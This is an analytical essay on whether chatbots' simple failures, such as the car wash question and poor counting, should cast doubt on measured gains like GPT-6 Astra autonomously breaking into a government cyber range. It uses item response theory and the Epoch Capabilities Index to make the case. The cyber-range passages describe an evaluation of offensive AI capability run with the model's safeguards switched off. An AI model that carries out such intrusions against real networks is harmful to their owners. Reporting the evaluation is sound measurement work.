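# Simple AI failures and measured capability gains: what psychometric ability models explain

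## The argument from a simple failure

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on enormous collections of writing, then train them further to hold conversations, write software and operate other programs. Most people know these models as chatbots. Programmers and security specialists also run them as agents, giving a model a goal and some tools and letting it work unattended for minutes or hours.

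Researchers judge how capable a model is mainly by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Everyone else tries the model or watches a clip of someone trying it. The two kinds of evidence often conflict, and many people then trust the clip. They reason that if a model cannot answer a question that any adult could answer, reports of its progress in a hard field, such as breaking into computer networks, are probably overblown. This reasoning works fairly well for people. Whether it works for AI models depends on assumptions that researchers can check one at a time, partly with psychometrics, which infers people's abilities from their answers to tests.

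### Failures and an advance in 2026

Late in 2026, one model showed both a simple failure and a measured capability gain within weeks. In November, *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of basic visual perception, compared models on 21 abilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them. The models did worst at counting. They averaged 16.0%, even with credit for a correct answer in any of three attempts, and none scored above 27.5%. For more than half of the counting questions, none of the eight models that the researchers tested before adding GPT-6 Astra gave a correct answer.

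On 1 December the British government's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), how the same model did on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, although the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). However, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*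 (Thesis9, 2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The year's best-known failure involves a task simpler than counting. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a user of the social network Mastodon, who told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four said walk, which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the question to 53 models for the software company Opper. On a single try, 42 of them said walk. When each model was asked ten times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Wunderlich also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive.

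In an April post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, offered an explanation of why people draw such different lessons from all this. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quotes him on a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability", with many people basing their opinion on one session with the free tier of ChatGPT. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy says that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbles silly questions while its best paid coding agent can spend an hour reorganising a whole code base, or find and exploit security holes. Few people use such agents. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) put OpenAI's paying subscribers at over 50 million among more than 900 million weekly users, and only a fraction of those subscribers run coding agents. Karpathy is not a neutral observer, as he has spoken of spending 16 hours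 a day giving orders to agents, but that does not affect whether his observation is correct.

### Five premises

Someone who sees the car wash answer and then doubts the news about Zero Energy is relying on something like the following.

1. Failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability.
2. A task that is easy for people is easy for the model.
3. One ability governs both the easy task and the hard one.
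4. The system that failed is the system that researchers measured.
5. One failure shows a standing weakness, which would also spoil harder work.

From these the sceptic concludes that the reported gain is doubtful.

All five are reasonable to believe about a human. If a candidate for a job in network security could not work out that a car has to be at the car wash, an interviewer would be right to worry. The interviewer knows that the question is easy for humans, that people who reason badly about everyday things tend to reason badly about networks, and that the candidate is the person described on the CV. For an AI model, each of the five needs its own evidence, and missing evidence for any of them weakens the conclusion but does not necessarily invalidate it. The conclusion is also a matter of degree, since a failure might lower confidence in a reported gain by a little or a lot.

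The fifth premise can also support much of the argument without the others. Even if models have many separate abilities, so that poor counting is no evidence about hacking skill in general, a long attack might still require some counting or some noticing of unstated conditions, and one failed step can ruin the whole attack. Wunderlich argues this way, asking how models that fail a one-step question will handle business processes with many steps. This version of the doubt doesn't assume a single general ability, but it does assume that the failure is lasting and that the hard task requires whatever failed.

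The same premises also support an inference in the opposite direction, from success on a hard task to success on an easy one. For example, a reader hears that GPT-6 Astra can break into a hardened network and concludes that it can surely count the boxes in a photograph. This assumes that success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, that what is hard for people is hard for the model, that one ability covers both tasks, that the system in the news is the one on the reader's phone, and that one success shows the model can do the task reliably. The same reasoning would have been wrong if applied from mathematics to reading clocks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports both a gold-medal score by Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the results of ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks.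 The best model on ClockBench read the time correctly in just over half the cases, compared with 90.1% for people.

The two inferences conflict for GPT-6 Astra. Its counting results and the five premises together imply that the model is weak, but its cyber results on Zero Energy imply that it is strong. Either a premise is false of this model or one of the results is flawed. The sceptic blames the cyber results. But the premises give no reason to reject those rather than the counting results, so the sceptic needs independent grounds for distrusting the cyber measurement.

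### What a score is a score of

A benchmark consists of items, which are single questions or tasks, and a marking rule. In the simplest case each item earns a 1 or a 0, and the score is the average:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

where *N* is the number of items and $x_i$ is the mark on item *i*. Nothing in this formula refers to talent. The score is the share of a particular list of items that a model got right, and a different list could give a different share.

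*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,145 car-wash-like requests that each hide an impossibility among distracting numbers, such as a plan for carrying water in a slotted spoon. A model passes an item if it points out the impossibility and declines to carry on. Of 12 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 54.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%. The four types of item are unequal in number. If each type counted equally, the scores would be 50.4% and 45.3%, and the lead would shrink by almost half. On items where a tool lacks a property it needs, like the spoon, GPT-5.5 leads by 52.8% to 30.3%. Which model appears to have more common sense therefore depends on the mix of items.

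How a benchmark's makers choose items matters as much as the mix. Wu and colleagues rewrote their questions and kept versions that a strong model got wrong. They warn that the benchmark exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Viral clips are selected in a similar way, since people rarely share videos in which the chatbot correctly says "drive". Still, Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning tended to be tripped up less often, which gives some support to the sceptic's third premise.

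Two sound tests of counting can give very different results. Two months before *HumanSightBench* reported its dismal figures, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reported that all six frontier models it covered, GPT-6 Astra among them, performed well on challenging perception tasks, including object counting. Both results can be correct because the tests use different pictures and questions. When a person scores 90% on an arithmetic exam, we expect a similar score on another arithmetic exam next week, because long experience with people supports that assumption. We have much less experience with language models, and what we have is a reason to be cautious about assuming the same of them.

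A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the settings, tools, prompts and amount of computing that testers use when they run a model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the car wash question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three different sets of instructions, 20 times each. With a short recipe for structured reasoning alone, the model answered "drive" all 20 times. With the same recipe inside two longer sets of instructions, of the sort a commercial product uses, it did so 6 times and 0 times. It would be odd to call any one of these figures the model's true ability. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues removed the misleading framing from questions that models had failed, the models could often supply the missing fact. The researchers call this a failure of "elicitation, not competence". That is a fair description of the cause, but a user who words a question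 in the ordinary way may still get the wrong answer.

Elicitation affects successes too. The institute's testers removed the safeguards and let the models work for many hours, so the Zero Energy result shows what GPT-6 Astra can do under those conditions. Someone who types a question into the free chatbot is using a different setup, and often a different model.

Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish strong models. According to Stanford HAI, tests intended to last for years now saturate in months. In April 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) cited ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that untrained people can solve, as a test that no leading model had mastered. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on it, along with 98% on the hardest tier of the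 mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. Stanford HAI also cites a review that judged 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, to be invalid, so a perfect score on a test like that would be suspicious.

Zero Energy was saturated on first use, at least for the two newest models. Their scores of 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12 show that both exceed the test's difficulty, but not by how much. The two models still differ in time and cost. Constantin reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's solutions, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's.

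### Mitchell's case for taking failures seriously

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the most considered version of the doubt in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). Mitchell grants that AI systems have done astonishing things, but argues that their failures are unlike human ones and have not gone away as the systems have improved. One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem about picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The remark doesn't affect the total, but irrelevant additions like it made every model they tested do substantially worse.

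Mitchell then turns to the benchmarks. A model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training, which is known as contamination. OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A model can also be right for the wrong reasons. One neural network learned to classify skin lesions partly by looking for a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one. (The car wash test produced a similar case. Perplexity's Sonar first said "drive" because walking burns calories and growing food pollutes. In all ten repeats it made the same argument but said "walk".) Tests designed for people pose another problem, because they rest on the assumption that nobody taking them has memorised much of the internet. Jobs also involve more than a set of separate tasks. Mitchell recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey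 Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and notes that ten years later there is a shortage of them.

Some of this evidence comes from older systems, GPT-4 and the lesion classifier, that differ greatly from the models of late 2026. Individual gaps also do close, as the one on ARC-AGI-3 did. Mitchell's broader claim that strange failures persist as AI systems grow stronger has held up better, and the November counting results support it.

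Mitchell's argument is also stronger than the inference from the five premises, because it does not treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model is stupid in general. Mitchell denies that an AI's skill at one task predicts its skill at similar ones, which comes close to rejecting the premise of a single ability. On this view, a bizarre mistake matters because it is a sign that the model gets its answers in some way that people do not, so a high score is not a safe guide to anything beyond the test. This counts against inferring general competence from an Olympiad medal at least as much as it counts against the reported gain.

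The argument is only partly convincing when applied to Zero Energy. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because the institute spent five months building a new network and the models solved it the first time it tested them. It also matters little whether an intruder gets in for the right reasons. The setup error is harder to dismiss, because it gave the models an unintended head start, the same sort of shortcut as the ruler in the photograph, and it would help to know how much they gained from it. Mitchell's distinction between tasks and jobs also applies, since attackers of real companies face defenders who notice them and respond, and Zero Energy had no defenders.

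## What one success or failure says about ability

The sceptic first assumes that failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how often able test-takers fail easy tasks, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't take into account. An average score also mixes the model's ability with the difficulty of the questions testers picked, as *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of formulas for separating the two. It comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different tests.

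### Four numbers for each item

IRT starts from a quantity that nobody can observe directly, the test-taker's ability, θ (theta). Every item has a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

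The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% at two units and 99.3% at five, and falls to 12% when ability is two units lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on any item. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies IRT to language models that mark exam answers, treating the models as the test-takers.

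Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model represents this with a discrimination parameter, *a*, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, so the chance of success is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). As ability goes from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above, the chance of success climbs from 12% to 88% with a discrimination of 2, but only from 38% to 62% with a discrimination of 0.5. If the discrimination is negative, better test-takers do worse, which usually means the item is bad.

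A third number, *c*, is a floor for guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who knows nothing still has a 25% chance of being right. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) leaves out the floor for video games, where random play scores badly. Breaking into a computer network is similar, since random actions are unlikely to succeed.

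The fourth number matters most for the sceptic's premise. It is an upper limit, *d*, below 1:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

If *d* is 0.95, even a test-taker of unlimited ability fails one time in twenty. The lapse rate is 1 − *d*. A lapse might be a misread question or an answer that breaks off halfway, and a marking error has the same effect on the score. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply a four-parameter version to language-model benchmarks and call the upper limit, *d*, "feasibility".

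Researchers have to estimate all of these numbers from a table of which systems answered which items correctly. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe one standard procedure. It starts with rough abilities, such as each system's count of right answers, and finds the item parameters that fit best. It then holds those parameters fixed, finds the abilities that fit best, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. All the estimates depend on which systems and items are in the table, so changing either can change them.

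### One failure on an easy item

Take two candidates, a strong one with θ = 3 and a weak one with θ = 0, and an easy item with difficulty −2 and discrimination 1. For now nobody guesses or lapses. The strong candidate fails this item 0.67% of the time and the weak one 11.9% of the time. A failure is therefore about 17.8 times as likely to come from the weak candidate. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it combines with earlier beliefs by multiplication:

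$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

An observer who started with even odds should now favour "weak" by 17.8 to 1. One who started at 100 to 1 for "strong" should still favour "strong", but only by 5.6 to 1. So the first premise is right if able test-takers never lapse.

If both candidates have a lapse rate of 5%, the weak one fails 16.3% of the time, not much more than before, while the strong one fails 5.6% of the time, over eight times as often as before. The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.9, so even a small lapse rate removes most of a single failure's value as evidence about ability. The 5% is only an illustration, since real lapse rates differ between models and tasks, and measuring them takes repeated attempts.

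The effect depends on how easy the item is.

| Difficulty of the failed item | Odds for "weak", no lapses | Odds for "weak", 5% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| −6 (trivial) | 20.0 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| −2 (easy) | 17.8 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 0 (even chance for the weak candidate) | 10.5 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 2 (hard) | 3.3 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |

If candidates never lapsed, failing an easier item would always be stronger evidence of low ability, but with lapses this no longer holds for the easiest items. Almost any failure on a trivial item is a lapse, whoever makes it, so it does little to distinguish weak candidates from strong ones. The most informative failures are on items that a weak candidate finds moderately hard. By contrast, people usually give the most attention to a chatbot's silliest mistakes.

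How much a failure tells us about ability also depends on how it was found. Suppose someone tries 100 different easy questions on a model and posts a clip if it gets any of them wrong. A viewer who sees only the clip learns that the model failed at least one of the 100 questions. Without lapses, that would happen 49% of the time with the strong candidate and almost always with the weak one, so the clip favours "weak" by only about 2 to 1. With lapses, it would happen more than 99% of the time even with the strong candidate, so the clip provides almost no evidence of which candidate the model is.

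However, lapses can't explain every failure. In Wunderlich's car wash test, 33 of 53 models were wrong in all ten repeats. At a lapse rate of 5%, ten lapses in a row would happen about once in ten trillion times. Lapses also can't explain GPT-6 Astra's poor counting in *HumanSightBench*, where no model scored above 27.5%. When failures are this regular, another assumption in the example must be wrong. The item may not be at −2 for these models, however easy it is for people, or it may depend on more than one ability.

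### Seven successes on ten hard items

Sceptics and enthusiasts rarely have only one observation. Suppose the candidate who failed the easy item also tries ten items of difficulty 2 and gets seven right. On each of these, the strong candidate succeeds 73.1% of the time and the weak one 11.9%. Multiplying the ratios for seven successes and three failures gives

$$\left(\frac{0.7311}{0.1192}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.2689}{0.8808}\right)^{3} \approx 9{,}290$$

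in favour of "strong". The easy failure then divides this by 17.8.

| Evidence | No lapses | 5% lapses |
|---|---|---|
| One failure on the easy item | 17.8 to 1 for "weak" | 2.9 to 1 for "weak" |
| Seven of ten hard items right | 9,290 to 1 for "strong" | 13,300 to 1 for "strong" |
| Both together | 522 to 1 for "strong" | 4,600 to 1 for "strong" |

The hard items outweigh the easy ones in both columns. It would take four easy failures to make the evidence favour "weak" without lapses, and nine with them. Allowing for lapses also strengthens the evidence from the hard items a little, because it makes the three failures weaker evidence of low ability and leaves the evidence from the successes unchanged.

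A second candidate might pass the easy item but only six of the ten hard ones. Both candidates would then have seven right answers out of eleven, and without lapses the odds for both would be 522 to 1. In the Rasch model, the estimated ability of people who take the same items depends only on how many they get right, not on which ones. With 5% lapses, the candidate who failed the easy item has the better odds, at 4,600 to 1 against about 850 to 1. Any reason to give the easy failure extra weight would have to come from outside this model.

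One such reason is that the odds only compare two candidates and do not show that either describes the model well. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call a system that does well on hard items and badly on easy ones "a strange specimen", and they propose a separate measure, generality, for how consistently a system handles easy problems before hard ones. Psychometricians also have person-fit statistics, which flag patterns of answers that the fitted curves make unlikely. Such a flag would show that a single ability with these difficulties is a poor summary of the model, not that the model is weak.

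Guessing strengthens the sceptic's case. If all eleven questions are multiple choice with four options and nobody lapses, the weak candidate gets 34% of the hard ones right, and the seven successes favour "strong" by only about 11 to 1. The easy failure then outweighs them, and the total favours "weak" by 1.6 to 1. With 5% lapses as well, the total favours "strong" by about 6 to 1. A shortcut in an agent's task has the same effect as a lucky guess, because it lets a weaker system succeed. The unintended head start in Zero Energy therefore makes the successes weaker evidence of ability to the extent that it would have helped a weaker model too.

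Testers can also choose more informative items. In the Rasch model, the expected information from an item is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success, so it is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance. For the strong candidate, one item of difficulty 2 carries about thirty times as much information as one of difficulty −2. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies this idea to answers from 192 language models to more than 5,000 safety questions, and reports predicting the models' performance from 1–3% of the questions.

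### When the answers depend on each other

We could multiply the ratios only because we assumed that answers are independent once ability is fixed. If we know that a candidate has θ = 3, learning that it got the first hard item right should not change our estimate of its chance of getting the second right.

The assumption that items are independent often fails. Ten hard items may be variations on one template, or all ten may depend on a trick that appeared in the training data. In the extreme case they amount to a single item. A crude correction is to count them as two independent items instead of ten, with the same proportion of successes. The ratio of 9,290 to 1 then shrinks to about 6 to 1. Without lapses, the easy failure now outweighs the hard successes, and the combined evidence favours "weak" by nearly 3 to 1. With 5% lapses, it still favours "strong", but only by a little over 2 to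 1.

In the Zero Energy runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts, but every attempt was on the same network. The result is therefore more like answering one hard item very reliably than answering 11 different hard items. It leaves little doubt that the model can break into that network under those conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can break into a different one. Repeated failures on similar questions should be discounted in the same way, because five questions built on the car wash trick don't provide five separate pieces of evidence about common sense.

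Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that current AI systems break the independence assumption systematically. In people, they say, it is fairly reasonable to treat mistakes as random noise around a true level. Models respond to the wording of a question, its formatting, the earlier conversation and the sampling settings, and these can shift many answers together. Jo and Wilson write this as

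$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the observed result on item *i*, $\theta_i$ is the capability that the tester wants to measure, and only $\epsilon_i$ is random. The other terms are shifts from the wording ($x_i$), the settings ($h$) and the context ($c$, which is not the guessing floor here). Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the car wash question, which went from always right to never right as the instructions changed, look like a large context term. More repeats under the same instructions would not have revealed it.

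Averaging over many natural wordings would help if the shifts cancel out. But a benchmark usually gives each question in a single wording that its makers chose, so testers have nothing to average over. The format can then inflate a whole set of successes or produce a whole set of failures.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind what is now the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each benchmark plays the part of an item, and a model's score on it takes the place of a right or wrong answer:

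$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which works like discrimination. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, under a fifth of the 6,802 in a full table, but could still place all the models on one scale because the benchmarks overlap. If models A and B share one benchmark and B and C share another, A and C can be compared through B even if they have no benchmark in common. To make these links firmer, they left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Linking models this way also gets around saturation, since a benchmark that current models all ace still places older models relative to each other.

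The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and therefore every predicted score. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. More data can't settle which version to use, so researchers have to choose a zero and a unit. In the 2025 paper, zero was the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and GPT-5's capability was 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5, just as 22°C is not 10% hotter than 20°C.

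How much a difference in ECI points changes a model's expected score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

In November 2026 the top values were 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By the formula, that five-point gap should mean a score of about 91% for Fable and 87% for Astra on WeirdML, and both models should score above 99% on ARC-AGI. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) had earlier given Astra 166, and Epoch AI warns that a model's value can shift when results for other models come in.

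Earlier that month, Álvarez and Barry (2026) had changed how Epoch AI fits the formula, as described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new version gives a range of plausible values for each model, which allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

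One wrong answer about a car wash barely changes an index like this, because it shifts the average of one benchmark among dozens by a fraction of a percent. Repeated lapses matter more, because the ECI formula has no upper limit below 100%. If a very able model lapses on 5% of ARC-AGI's items, its score stops at 95%, the same score the formula gives a model only 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty. That benchmark alone would understate the model's ability, perhaps badly.

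Perfect scores cause the reverse problem. In the formula, only infinite capability gives exactly 100%, so Epoch AI trims such scores to 99.9% before fitting. On ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% corresponds to 22 points above. The full fit uses many benchmarks, which reduces the difference. Tim H (2026) raised the issue in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

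Using averages for whole benchmarks also has a drawback. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves would in effect give it double weight, even though no answers had changed. They chose averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They also accept that no single number fully describes a model, and Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounts for 81% of the variation on average.

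### Small and lopsided samples

The worked example assumed that abilities and difficulties were known. In practice researchers have to estimate them, which is awkward with AI data. Where a human exam may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, an AI benchmark is likely to have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, many of them closely related.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well four common estimation methods recover known abilities and item parameters. They generated artificial answers using realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, across 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods worked at that size, but could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few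 models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

Neither condition is rare. In *Messier* (2026), a large collection of results from benchmarks for agents, the fitted abilities have a long tail of weak models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise item parameters than a large human sample. As a partial remedy, it suggests using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which some evaluation systems record. This is more informative than a right or wrong score because it distinguishes a model that was 55% sure of the correct answer from one that was 99% sure.

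*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Its difficulty estimates came from only 12 models, so the researchers repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average. This check is useful but fairly weak, because each refit used 11 of the same 12 models. A different set of models might give different difficulties, and stable estimates can still be wrong.

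Jiang and colleagues simulated answers to individual questions, so their results do not carry over directly to the ECI, which uses benchmark averages. But the ECI also covers few models by psychometric standards, so a lead of a point or two between neighbouring models may vanish with the next update. The 522 to 1 ratio in the worked example would also be less extreme if the difficulties were uncertain, though the errors would have to be large to reverse it.

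### Does capability have a unit?

The EA Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection, that even perfect estimates would not show *how much* better one model is than another. For ECI scores to show this, a rise from 100 to 110 would have to be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, just as a centimetre is the same length anywhere on a ruler. Epoch AI says that in theory it is, in the sense that the two rises should be equally impressive.

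In reply, the essay argues that the S-shaped curve creates this equality. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below a benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. The second gap is twice the first only because the formula uses the logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. The essay concedes that the choice of curve alone changes the overall picture little. Its larger concern is that benchmark makers design their tests to separate the models available at the time.

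In one of the best-known findings from the index, Epoch AI reports that the top ECI value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. According to the essay, many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time, and benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes around 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Part of the acceleration might therefore come from tests shifting towards what the new models do well, though the author calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

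According to the essay, there are two possible solutions, but neither is satisfactory. One is to collect benchmarks with equal slopes and use the Rasch model, where a unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. This gives a proper unit, but it measures the ability to answer benchmark questions, which may relate unevenly to real capability. The other is Mokken scaling, which drops the assumption about the curve's shape but gives only an order, without distances.

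Testers can measure a model's chance of success on a single item by asking it the same question many times, starting afresh each time. Psychometricians can't do this with people, who remember questions they have seen. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, this makes the conditions for a true interval scale testable. One condition is that if an item is harder than another for one model, it must be harder for all of them. The textbook's caveats include sampling error and the possibility that the items measure several abilities. Testing these conditions can answer the objection that the scale's intervals are pure convention, but passing would not show that the scale measures capability.

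The lack of a unit matters less to the sceptic's argument than it might seem, because the likelihood ratios use only the chances of success, and relabelling the ability scale, even unevenly, does not change those chances. The essay also accepts that models can still be roughly ranked without a unit. GPT-6 Astra broke into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not, which is a gain in any units. The objection does have force against the National Cyber Security Centre's description of this gain as a "major step change", because that is a claim about its size.

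### Choosing IRT is itself a theory

Jo and Wilson argue that plain averages and IRT estimates each assume a theory of what capability is, usually an unstated one, so replacing an average with an IRT estimate is more than a technical improvement. A plain average treats all questions as equally informative and defines capability as the expected score on that mix of questions. In IRT, capability is a hidden quantity that produces the answers, and some answers reveal more about it than others.

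Two test-takers with the same percentage score can have different estimated abilities. Suppose a test has two items, both of difficulty 0, one with discrimination 2 and the other with 0.5. Ann gets only the first right and Ben only the second, so each scores 50%. In the two-parameter model, Ann's best-fitting ability is about +0.86 and Ben's is about −0.86, because the item Ann passed separates strong from weak test-takers far more sharply. Whether Ann is really more capable depends on why that item separates them so well. It may capture what we care about or some quirk that strong models happen to share, and the fit can't show which.

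Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state their theory and defend it. They do not say that IRT is the wrong choice, or that any one theory is best. One alternative they describe, the cognitive diagnostic model, replaces the continuous scale of ability with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. In one version, each item requires a set of skills. A test-taker who lacks any of them can pass the item only by a guess or a shortcut, while one who has them all can still fail it through a slip.

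This version is closer to how sceptics reason about the car wash. If the failure was not a slip, the model lacks some skill, and its ability to do any hard task that needs that skill is in doubt, however many other hard tasks it has passed. But successes count more heavily here too, because a model that keeps passing a hard task without shortcuts either has every skill the task needs or can do the task without the one it lacks.

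## Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

A failure on an easy item counts heavily against a model only if the item is easy for that model. In the worked example, the easy item had a difficulty of −2 for both candidates. To apply the same arithmetic to a real failure, a sceptic needs a difficulty value for the item, and usually assumes the item is easy because adults rarely fail it. This relies on the second premise, that an item's difficulty for people carries over to models.

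### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

In IRT, an item's difficulty depends on whose answers researchers use to estimate it. In Wunderlich's car wash test, 71.5% of the people said "drive", compared with 21% of the models on a single try. If we set each group's average ability at zero and ignore the spread within the group, the question's difficulty under the Rasch model is about −0.9 for people and +1.3 for models.

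An invented example shows how far this can go.

| Item | People who pass | Difficulty for people | Models that pass | Difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes in a photograph | 88% | −2 | 12% | 2 |
| Notice an unstated condition | 73% | −1 | 27% | 1 |
| Add twenty long numbers | 27% | 1 | 73% | −1 |
| Find a bug in unfamiliar code | 12% | 2 | 88% | −2 |

The two groups rank the items in exactly opposite orders, and neither order is wrong. Both groups average 50%, so you can't see the difference in their overall scores.

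Suppose that a model is either the strong or the weak candidate from the worked example, and that neither candidate guesses or lapses. If the model miscounts the boxes, the human difficulty of −2 gives odds of 17.8 to 1 that it is the weak candidate, as before, but the difficulty for models, 2, gives only 3.3 to 1. Using human difficulty also overstates the evidence from a success. If the model finds the bug, human difficulty gives odds of 6.1 to 1 that it is the strong candidate, while difficulty for models gives 1.1 to 1.

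Allowing for a lapse rate of 5% changes the odds from the failure but not those from the success. The failure now favours "weak" by about 2.9 to 1, whichever difficulty the reader uses. In this example, therefore, using human difficulties misleads an enthusiast more than a sceptic.

### Measurement invariance

Educational testers have long had to deal with a milder version of this problem, because they give one test to many kinds of student. They call a test measurement-invariant if the chance of passing each item depends only on ability and not on the group a test-taker belongs to:

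$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, \text{group}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \theta)$$

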